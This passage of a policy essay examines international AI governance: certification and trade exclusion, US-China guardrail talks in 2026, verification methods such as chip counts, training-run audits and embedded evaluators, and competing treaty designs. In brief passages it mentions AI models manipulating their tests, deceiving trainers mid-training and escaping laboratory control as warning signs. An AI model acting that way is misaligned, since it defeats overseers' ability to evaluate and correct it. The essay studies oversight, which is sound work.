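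The proposal is also unclear about where civilian AI ends and military AI begins. One passage separates them by who builds the system, and another by the context in which people use it. Suppose a company trains a general model for the public and an army later uses it to plan operations. The model is civilian under the first test, but the second puts the army's use of it outside the rules. The first test is better for a safety standard because the worst dangers can arise during training, before anyone has used the model.

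The proposal starts with civilian systems for three reasons. First, companies lead the field. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the federal government. Second, the leading countries are already discussing rules on civilian products, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. Third, armies buy much of their technology from civilian suppliers, so civilian standards should indirectly influence military systems. They should also give governments practice in monitoring.

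The first reason still looks sound in 2026, since the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents that companies disclosed this year all began in commercial laboratories, though an army would be less likely to disclose such an incident. But certification itself could change this pattern, because stricter civilian rules would give governments more to gain from moving work into exempt military programs.

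Aviation offers a partial answer. The treaty that created ICAO excludes military aircraft but requires governments to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for military ones. An AI agreement could include a similar duty to prevent escapes from military laboratories. It could also apply its rules to any model that is sold to civilian customers, even if only in another version. That would cover the general models that armies buy today, but not a secret model that a state builds only for itself. For secret models, the registry of specialised chips that Trager and colleagues recommend could at least show how much computing power a country had set aside for undeclared purposes.

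### Tracing AI through supply chains

Trager and colleagues say states should allow a product to be imported only if any AI involved in its development was trained in a certified country. Under this rule, a car would be illegal to import if engineers had used a model trained elsewhere to write a few lines of its braking software. Nobody could discover this by looking at the car, and the manufacturer may not know it either. AI leaves fewer traces than steel, whose origin a customs officer can find from its paperwork and, if necessary, by testing a sample.

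Open-weight models make a developer's country a less reliable guide to a model's origin. A developer in a certified country can download a model from an uncertified one, train it further and sell it under a new name. It can also train its own model on the other model's answers, which leaves no part of the original file in the new model. The country of training is also a weak guide, because a company based in country C could rent a data centre in certified country A and run the whole project remotely.

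The proposers acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and say export control systems will have to develop further. They also point to chain-of-custody auditing, in which each business in a supply chain records where its inputs came from. The Forest Stewardship Council uses it for timber because certified and uncertified planks look the same. Technical standards now exist for marking the origin of digital files.

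Chain-of-custody records could work for a narrow rule. A cloud company knows which models it hosts, and a manufacturer that puts a chatbot in a toy knows whose model it licensed. Members could require both to declare the model and where it was trained, and fine them heavily for false statements. Inspectors could check most of the important declarations because there are few frontier developers and large hosts. The records would not work for the car, because an engineer may have pasted in code from any of a dozen tools.

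The narrow rule is also easier to defend legally. Banning car imports would restrict an enormous amount of trade and do little to prevent a pandemic or a cyberattack, and banning the model itself would be an obvious, less restrictive alternative. Members would do better to exclude only models, services that give access to them, and products that run them.

### Countries too large to exclude

Exclusion would cost country C's developers up to 60% of their revenue. Developers in a larger country, L, earn $100 billion, with $70 billion coming from home and $30 billion from member countries, so the same penalty would cost them at most 30%. L's government might accept that loss if it thought its developers would take the lead in AI under lax rules.

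If the United States and China did not join, members would have to cut off their own hospitals, banks and software companies from most of the best systems, and everyone would know they were unlikely to do it. Other countries could hardly use chip controls against the United States either, because American companies design most of the advanced chips. The controls may put pressure on China, but using them this way would be less fair, as a later section discusses.

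A large member that leaves could also bring down the rest of the scheme. Suppose five members make up 95% of the world market for AI, and each stays only while the other members' markets are worth enough to it:

| Member | Share of world market | Smallest combined share of other members that keeps it in |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 30% |
| B | 25% | 50% |
| C | 15% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 20% |
| E | 10% | 20% |

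At first every member has reason to stay. Then a new government in A withdraws for domestic reasons, even though A would have been better off staying. That reduces the value of the other members' markets to 35% for B, so B leaves. The value for C then falls to 20%, and C leaves. D and E are left with 10% each, so they leave too.

Trager and colleagues recognise this danger. If a few key markets left, they write, others might follow, and the version with compulsory trade restrictions could shrink to the weaker, voluntary one or disappear. Their main reply is that the same mechanism works in the other direction while the large markets stay in. Each new member makes exclusion more expensive for the countries still outside, and no government has to find the political will to punish a violator, because the restrictions are already law. They also cite a 2022 study of international treaties, which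 found that agreements enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

Membership would also be attractive to the leading countries, which would keep foreign inspectors out of their laboratories and could have reserved places on the governing board, as the countries most advanced in nuclear technology have at the IAEA. Such privileges may be necessary to get the United States and China to join, but they make it harder for the organisation to refuse either of them a certificate. A rule that board members can't vote on their own country's audit would help a little.

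The precedents suggest that the proposers are right about most countries but too optimistic about the largest. Mexico changed its aviation law for the sake of market access, and countries from Iceland to Pakistan changed their financial laws because they had been put on a public list. No comparable pressure has yet forced the United States, China or the EU to give up a rule it wanted to keep. Certification could therefore extend an agreement among the leading AI powers to other countries, but those powers would first have to accept the standard for their own reasons.

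## Compliance between the United States and China

A common standard depends on the United States and China, which build most of the leading models and are too large for other countries to exclude. If only one of them accepts the standard, it has the same reason to leave as a country that is bound alone in the two-country game.

Wagman argues that neither the United States nor China would benefit if AI systems escaped control or gave someone the means to cause a biological catastrophe. But each would risk falling behind if it restrained its own developers while the other country's developers advanced in secret. In the shared-loss game, strict rules are a country's better choice only if it is more than 83% confident that its rival has them too.

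A company's word can't give either government confidence that the other country is complying. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Chinese officials had no independent way to confirm this, and American officials would have the same problem if DeepSeek made the same promise.

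### The talks of 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side, said in May that the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. He doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes his plan to "put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values on this" and then take them to the world.

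In July, staff at AI companies petitioned for tools to control the pace of AI development. People who disagree about when to slow down can all support such a request, because having the tools does not commit anyone to using them.

Amodei published his plan in September. It has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
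- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The steps need not come strictly in that order. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that training stops. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger.

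China comes in only at the third step of Amodei's proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei restates that step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request to help preserve an American lead. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that democracies alone can't govern risks as large as the ones Amodei describes, and calls for a UN process on verification that draws on arms control between rivals.

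Beijing's public response that month favoured talks and human control of AI in general terms. On the morning of 24 September, before his White House summit with President Xi Jinping, President Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, with Trump beside him, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

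Bessent had already met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The meeting was the first on AI between the two countries under Trump. China's commerce ministry described it as their first AI dialogue, but American and Chinese officials had met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

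### What the two governments agreed

After the summit, Washington released its official text on 25 September and Beijing released its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI clauses of both. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" ("super intelligence") and a bilateral channel for SI incidents. The Chinese clauses are almost identical, but they use "AI" instead of "SI" and schedule the next exchange "in November" rather than "by November".

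These clauses commit the two governments to talk and to set up a channel, but don't oblige either to test a model, limit a training run or admit an inspector. Sarah Kreps, a co-author of the certification proposal, gave one reason in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, she said, but find it hard to "take aggressive action together" because they value AI for competition.

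On 10 November Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

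The next day, Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported a more general call by Xi for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control (*Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the military pledge would work.

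By early December the position was roughly this:

| Measure | Status | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed, in both official texts | A published account of a separate November session |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed, in both official texts | A threshold for alerts and a duty to respond |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Agreed, by Bessent's account | A way to check it |
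| "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed in principle, by Trump's account | A definition |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent | Chinese confirmation and a timetable |
| Limits on pace, with verification | Proposed by Amodei and others | The support of both governments |

The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel is the most concrete result, but neither government has said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. For example, it is unclear whether the United States would have had to report July's attack on Hugging Face, which did little economic damage. A shared severity scale would settle such cases in advance.

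Even with a well-designed channel, each government chooses what to share, and the other may not answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to establish a habit of talking before an emergency.

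### How each side could check the other

If the two countries ever agree on a limit, they could use five main methods to check compliance.

#### Declarations

Each government would tell the other where its large data centres are, how many AI chips they hold and which big training runs its companies plan. A declaration proves little by itself, but the other side can check it against other evidence. If China declared eight large data centres and a satellite photographed a ninth, American officials could cite the false declaration and demand an explanation.

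Declarations leave out whatever a government decides to hide. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq declared nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency while running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the agency's inspectors regularly visited. The agency later sought wider powers to visit undeclared locations.

A full list of data centres would also help an enemy choose targets for bombs or cyberattacks, and a list of planned training runs would reveal a company's strategy. Governments could reduce the second problem by declaring a run's size but not its purpose.

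#### Chips and data centres

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are easier to find than software. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second during training, or 3.5 × 10^19 a day. It draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts once its share of cooling and other equipment is included. A run that lasts 90 days would therefore need:

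| Calculations in the run | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | about 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
| 10^25 | about 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^26 | about 32,000 | 45 megawatts |

Satellites and electricity records could probably reveal the largest AI training sites, although they might not distinguish them from ordinary data centres. The smallest sites would fit on one floor of an office building. Newer chips need less space and power for the same work, so a training run of a given size gets easier to hide every year.

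Inspectors would also have to account for nearly every chip. If a country owned two million H100s and inspectors could trace 98% of them, the missing 40,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 calculations in 72 days.

Inspectors couldn't rely on American sales records to track the chips Chinese companies use. Bessent says that these companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, because China is building its own. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese chip factories as well. They would also have to check the computing power that some Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, a practice that Washington moved to restrict in November.

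A chip count exposes few trade secrets, but it discloses a country's total computing power, which each military would like to know about the other. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show how the chips are used, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one.

#### Training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check how chips have been used. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including the code, the training data in order and copies of the weights at regular intervals. Later, an inspector picks parts of the run at random and repeats them on trusted machines. If the record is accurate, repeating a part from one saved copy of the weights produces the next copy, and the copies match the chips' fingerprints.

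The inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the computation. Suppose a developer divides its record into 10,000 equal segments and falsifies 5% of them. An inspector who repeats 60 random segments, or 0.6% of the original computation, has a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment (1 − 0.95^60).

This method can show how large a training run was and which data went into it. It can't detect a run on undeclared chips, and an accurate record doesn't show that the finished model is safe, so the inspector would still need to test for dangerous abilities. The chips must also save their fingerprints accurately, and each government would distrust chips that the other had made or modified.

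The record contains the weights, the data and the training methods, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. One way to protect them is to repeat the segments inside a sealed facility that releases only a pass or a fail. Nuclear laboratories have worked on similar devices, which would measure a warhead and show inspectors only a green or red light. It is hard to convince the host that the device leaks nothing and the inspector that the host hasn't tampered with it. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, hostile teams that knew each other's capabilities took more risks, which is another reason to release only the result.

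#### Evaluators inside companies

Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on the pace of AI development. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Embedded evaluators could notice things that satellites and chip counts would not reveal, such as a safety test that managers cut short or a model that begins to deceive its trainers halfway through a run. They would miss any project that their host company hid from them and anything that happened at another company. They could also learn almost all of the host company's secrets.

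The two leading American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have started embedding independent evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of the evaluator METR had employee-like access. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, now wants a law requiring embedded evaluators at all frontier companies.

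Embedded evaluators are real progress for the American public, but they would not reassure a cautious official in Beijing. Wagman writes that they solve the problem "inside the lab, not between strategic rivals". The companies chose the evaluators, who come from American and British organisations and have no duty to report to China. The US government could order them to keep quiet about classified work. Even a truthful report on Anthropic and OpenAI would leave out a secret project at another company or an intelligence agency. American officials would have the same doubts about evaluators DeepSeek had chosen in China.

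The two governments could instead choose evaluators together, perhaps from Singapore or another country both can work with. The evaluators would have the same access in each country and give both governments the same reports. This would address the suspicion of bias, but both governments would have to give foreigners access to their best models, and neither seems close to doing so.

#### Whistleblowers

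An employee can reveal a project that inspectors did not know to look for. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18%.

History suggests that those figures are optimistic for a state that punishes disclosure. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and after joining it the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Most of the staff knew only their own part of the work, and those who knew more had good reason to fear the state.

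Whistleblowing would be an uneven check today because it is riskier in China than in the United States. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly warned about the race towards self-improving AI. A Chinese engineer who did something similar could face prosecution under broad state secrets laws. American staff on a classified project could also go to prison, but the United States has a freer press and more ways to raise concerns about ordinary company work. Even if an agreement required both countries to protect people who report to an international body, it would probably still produce more reports of American violations than Chinese ones.

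Whistleblowers also choose what to disclose, so a report of one violation may reveal unrelated secrets. A confidential office that accepts only evidence about the agreement would limit the damage.

### Two designs for an agreement

Wagman would not negotiate a permanent speed limit. She wants the two countries to agree in advance on warning signs that a dangerous capability is approaching, and on which development steps must slow or pause if it is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. Her examples include:

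- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- an unusual jump in computing power
- changes that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, asks for far more. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would keep clusters of AI chips larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s in monitored facilities. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence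 closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

The low cut-off for chips follows from the limit on training. About 320 H100s could reach 10^24 calculations in 90 days, while 16 would need about five years. The research ban has a similar purpose, because if somebody found a way to get the same ability with a tenth of the computation, a cluster too small to need monitoring could do what once took 160 chips.

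| | Wagman's warning signs | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| When restrictions begin | When agreed signs appear | As soon as the treaty takes effect |
| What stops or slows | Specified development steps | Large training runs and some research |
| Evidence that matters most | Events inside laboratories | The location and use of chips |
| Duties on paper | The same for both | The same for both |
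| Who feels them first | The country in the lead | Both at once |

Identical duties can have unequal effects. Under Wagman's design, the leading country will usually see the warning signs first. Suppose an American developer sees one six months before its Chinese rival. If only that developer has to slow down, the rival can catch up, and the United States will be reluctant to agree. If both countries have to slow down, Chinese developers must hold back because of a danger that their own models don't yet pose. The United States could also report a warning sign just to stop China from catching up, so China would want to see the evidence.

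MIRI's ceiling is the same for everyone, but the two countries would give up different things. The United States has far more computing power, so it would have to leave more of it idle or switch it to permitted uses. China would lose its chance to catch up by training better models, while American companies kept the stronger models they already had. Each government could therefore believe it was giving up more.

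The research ban is harder to apply equally. A ban on publishing certain ideas would face a constitutional challenge in the United States, where courts strongly protect speech. China's government could impose such a ban more easily, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether Chinese researchers had stopped the banned research or had only stopped publishing it. Counting chips doesn't help much, because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard and test it on a small cluster.

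Wagman's design is closer to what the two governments have been willing to discuss, and it lets companies keep working until a warning sign appears. But it depends on evidence from inside laboratories, which is the hardest kind for a rival to obtain. One of her warning signs may also be present already, since Amodei attributes a speed-up in AI development to AI's role in building its successors. If so, negotiators would have to set the trigger above today's level or slow development as soon as they signed.

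MIRI's treaty relies more than Wagman's design on things inspectors can count, at least for large training runs. However, it would end new frontier training in both countries, and Trump and Amodei both reject a halt. For now, a limit on the largest runs that could be tightened if warning signs appear seems more realistic than either design in full. It would restrict fewer developers than MIRI's treaty and give inspectors more to check than Wagman's warning signs alone.

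### Imperfect verification

A determined government can hide something from any inspector. Critics conclude that an agreement would restrain only the side that keeps it and give that side a false sense of security.

American arms control negotiators faced this objection during the Cold War. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan, argued that verification was good enough if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. Small violations could go unnoticed without defeating the treaty's purpose. Wagman applies a similar test to AI. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be detectable and have consequences serious enough to deter it.

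In the first game, a country gained 2 by relaxing its rules while its rival stayed strict. If the penalty is 3, cheating leaves the country worse off on average as long as the chance of getting caught in time is above two-thirds. If the penalty is 10, a chance above 20% is enough.

Catching a violation in time is harder. Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to gain a decisive lead, inspectors have a 15% chance of discovering it each month, and the other country needs four months to respond. Inspectors must then discover the project within the first eight months. They have a 73% chance of doing so, which is just high enough for a penalty of 3 to deter the project. If AI speeds up research so much that the project takes only six months, inspectors have two months to discover it. Their chance of doing so drops to 28%, and the penalty would have to exceed 7.

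No court could impose such a penalty on the United States or China. The most likely consequence of cheating is that the other country would stop complying too. As in the repeated game, that threat deters only a government that expects the competition to continue. Limits therefore need to apply well before AI reaches a decisive level, when a country that cheats would still be far from that level.

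In 1983 the United States detected a large radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989, then agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived those six years partly because one unfinished radar did not change the military balance. A hidden AI training run could matter much sooner, which would leave less time to resolve a dispute over compliance.

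False alarms are also a danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance that China cheats in a given year, and American monitoring would catch 80% of cheating but also raise an alarm in 10% of honest years. Only about 30% of alarms would then be real. If Washington resumed unrestricted development after every alarm, it would usually be punishing a country that had complied, and the agreement would probably collapse.

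Each side therefore needs the right to ask about a suspicious site and to inspect it quickly if the answer is unconvincing. They could use the incident channel agreed in September for these questions, but only if someone at the other end has a duty to answer by a deadline.

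## National sovereignty and who may set the rules

Inspections by a rival country would let foreigners judge what a company may do in its own country. Even if the inspections worked perfectly, citizens could fairly ask who gave the inspectors that right.

### The case for national control

People put up with laws they dislike partly because they can change them. A voter who thinks a safety rule is foolish can support a party that promises to repeal it. The sovereignty objection is that an international AI standard takes this power away, because no country's voters alone can repeal the standard or dismiss the officials who wrote it.

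Suppose 60 countries join a treaty that limits how much an AI model may help a novice make a pathogen. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limit for everyone, as under the Montreal Protocol, and 40 governments vote to halve it. In one country that voted against the change, the new limit blocks a model that rural clinics with few doctors depend on. Even if every adult in that country wanted the old limit back, its government would have to persuade 39 others to restore it. The country could leave the treaty, but it might then lose access to the members' markets.

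Scientists can estimate how many patients the model helps and how much it adds to the risk of an engineered epidemic, but weighing the two is a political choice that better expertise would not settle. People in countries with few doctors may reasonably choose differently from people in countries with many.

The best reply starts from the same principle. If people should have a say in the rules they live under, they should also have a say in the dangers that others impose on them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that about a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, and that more than three quarters of them are outside the United States. Under purely national rules, over 750 million people therefore use systems whose training and testing they cannot influence by voting.

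Some governments have asked for international rules as a defence of self-government. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that a global framework was necessary to limit the power of "a few countries and private companies" over everyone else, according to the transcript *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (United Nations, 2025). Algeria's minister wanted the UN's new dialogue on AI to protect sovereignty, including states' control over their own data.

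Governments that their people cannot remove also appeal to sovereignty. In September 2026, Russia's deputy UN ambassador said that states should decide on controls at the national level, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report from China's state news agency. Russia can appeal to the legal equality of states, but it can hardly use the argument about voters.

The sovereignty objection is strong for rules whose effects are mostly domestic, such as those on what a chatbot may say about religion or an election. It is much weaker for a model that could help start a pandemic, because one country's mistake could harm people everywhere. A standard limited to dangers that cross borders would answer much of the objection, although the rural clinics would still lose their model.

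### What Washington has rejected and what it has signed

American resistance to international control of AI predates Trump's second term. In 2024 the Biden administration published a paper that resisted the central role a UN advisory panel had recommended for the UN, according to Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*.

The language became blunter under Trump. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". Accounts of his next words differ. The UN's summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, continues "in global governance of AI", while the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* has "and global governance of AI". The first version could leave room for looser arrangements, but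 five months later, in New Delhi, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

In that speech he argued that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. He said international efforts were either "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The same month, the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

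Kratsios overlooked a third possibility, which the United States has accepted in aviation since the 1940s. If a member of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, cannot follow one of the agency's safety standards, it may notify the agency of the difference. The standard still has real effects, but each government keeps final authority within its own country. This arrangement would suit rules on labelling AI content better than a limit on AI help with pathogens, where one exemption could endanger everybody.

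His appeal to local rule is also hard to reconcile with policy inside the United States, where the White House has asked Congress to override state AI laws it finds cumbersome. Californians elected the legislature that passed S.B. 53. Replying that the nation is the proper unit of self-government would require an argument beyond the value of local rules.

Kratsios offered other countries what he called "real AI sovereignty", meaning that they would own and use the best available technology, much of it American. Many others in New Delhi understood sovereignty in a similarly practical way. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* found that many panellists preferred meeting specific national needs to building large models from scratch. Owning a data centre gives a country more control than renting one abroad, but not authority over the companies whose models run there. Four months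 after Kratsios spoke, Washington's export directive barred non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, a decision in which foreign voters had no say.

The United States still opposed global governance of AI at the UN in September 2026. Kratsios said worries about control of AI were no reason to constrain it "with new global governance structure", in remarks quoted in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

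UN officials say they have not proposed what he opposes. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, had already replied in 2025 that regulation stays with sovereign jurisdictions. Gill is right about the UN's present powers. Still, the fear of drift has some basis, because governments that ignore the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations on money laundering can lose foreign investment, even though the recommendations are not a treaty.

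Within days of Kratsios's warning, the United States and China agreed to set up the AI incident channel. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In New Delhi, the United States had signed an AI partnership with India that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship", as the Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* reports. On 19 November, Trump discussed "minimum guardrails" with Xi and also told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

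These positions are more consistent than they look. The United States rejects an authority above the state, but it has shown that it will discuss shared rules with a rival if it negotiates them directly. The agreements are between named governments, create no body that could overrule one of them, and allow the United States to withdraw.

Minimum guardrails agreed between the United States and China could be worse for other countries than a UN treaty. If the two governments expected other countries to adopt their guardrails, Kenya and Brazil would have no vote on them, whereas each would have one vote on a UN treaty.

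### Treaties, trade conditions and foreign laws

"Rules from outside" covers arrangements that leave a country with very different amounts of control.

| | Treaty the country has joined | Standard it must meet to trade | Foreign law that reaches its companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The government gives it on joining | The government gives it under economic pressure | Nobody asks the government |
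| Say over changes | A vote, sometimes a veto | None, unless it belongs to the body that sets the standard | None, though it can lobby |
| Way out | Withdraw after a notice period | Give up the market | Its companies give up the market |
| Example in AI | MIRI's draft treaty | The proposed IAIO certificate | The EU AI Act |

A treaty is the easiest way to set international rules to defend, because a government chose it and a later government can usually leave. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, for example, lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A right to leave protects voters who change their minds, but in a safety agreement it also weakens everyone else's protection, so a long notice period is a reasonable compromise.

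When access to member markets depends on certification, a country may be formally free to refuse the standard but have almost no practical ability to do so. A country whose developers earn 60% of their revenue in member markets will probably accept the certificate on whatever terms it can get, while a country with a huge home market can refuse. The sovereignty objection is therefore most serious for the countries with the least power to press it, and letting them vote on the standard would help them more than a formal right to refuse it.

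A foreign law needs no consent from the company's home government. The EU AI Act is the most important example for frontier models.

### How the EU AI Act reaches abroad

The EU sets conditions for selling AI in Europe and does not claim direct authority over laboratories in California or Hangzhou. Some of these conditions, such as the required evaluations, concern work that a developer did elsewhere. The AI Act's preamble also says that a provider's policy for complying with EU copyright law should apply regardless of where the training took place. A foreign provider normally has to appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact. The Act applies more broadly to AI systems than to the models inside them. It can cover a foreign provider or user whose system produces output that people use in the EU, even if the provider never sold the system there.

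Companies may apply a European rule everywhere because that is cheaper than making a separate version for Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". It is strongest when a product is hard to split into versions for different markets. Suppose the evaluations the EU requires cost a developer $50 million, a separate European model would cost $500 million, and European sales bring in $3 billion. The developer will run the evaluations on its one model, and users in Kenya will get the same tested model without any Kenyan law.

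AI only partly fits this pattern. Developers can't easily train a separate model for each market, so the EU can influence how they test models used around the world. But they can easily vary access by region. A company can switch on a filter for European users only, or delay the European launch, as Meta and Apple did with some products. The Act will therefore probably spread tests and documentation further than it spreads limits on use.

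Other governments may also copy the EU's text. It gives small ministries ready-made definitions, and local companies that sell to Europe already have to follow it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, singles out "high-impact" uses much as the EU singles out high-risk ones, and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with a similar risk-based structure in December 2024. But not every government follows the EU. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and has no fines. Governments that choose to copy European rules can still amend them, so this is the least troubling way for those rules to spread.

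The US government treats the EU's digital rules largely as an attack on American business. In February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. In April, the US mission in Brussels urged the European Commission not to adopt the draft Code of Practice, according to Bloomberg. Meta refused to sign the final Code in July, and its head of global affairs said parts of it went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Google signed the whole Code but warned that it could slow AI in Europe.

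The EU later postponed its rules on high-risk systems but kept the duties on frontier models. It is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed to the delay, because Airbus, Mistral and dozens of other European companies had also asked for a pause.

The complaint that the Act is undemocratic has some force, because the Act affects how American engineers work and Americans cannot vote for the European Parliament. But Europeans cannot vote for Congress either, and without the Act they would have to accept whatever tests a Californian company chose to run on a product sold to them. American companies were also among the nearly 1,000 participants in drafting the Code, and they can challenge a fine in court.

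The United States uses the same kind of power more aggressively. Its export controls can bar a factory in Taiwan from shipping chips to China because the factory used American tools, even if no part of the sale takes place in the United States. If regulating foreign companies through their dependence on a market or a technology violates sovereignty, American chip controls violate it at least as much as the AI Act does.

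### Four costs of coordination

A common standard would reduce the differences between countries' laws. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) lists four drawbacks of doing this: governments lose some sovereignty, they can try fewer policies, negotiation is slow, and shared rules may fit local conditions less well.

Supporters answer that the standard would be only a minimum, so any country could set stricter rules. This reduces some of the drawbacks much more than others.

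A minimum standard lets a country set stricter rules but not looser ones, so the rural clinics would still lose their model. Even a country that wants stricter rules may be constrained, because safety rules can conflict with other protections. If the minimum required developers to keep records of suspicious biology questions for five years, a country could not keep a privacy law that required deletion after 30 days.

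Trade law can make it hard for a country to set rules stricter than an international minimum. International food standards allowed residues of certain growth hormones in beef, but the EU banned beef from cattle treated with them. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against the ban because the EU had not based it on an adequate risk assessment. A government that required twice the agreed testing of AI models could face a similar complaint. An AI treaty would have to state that members may apply stricter rules to foreign products as long as they apply the same rules to their own.

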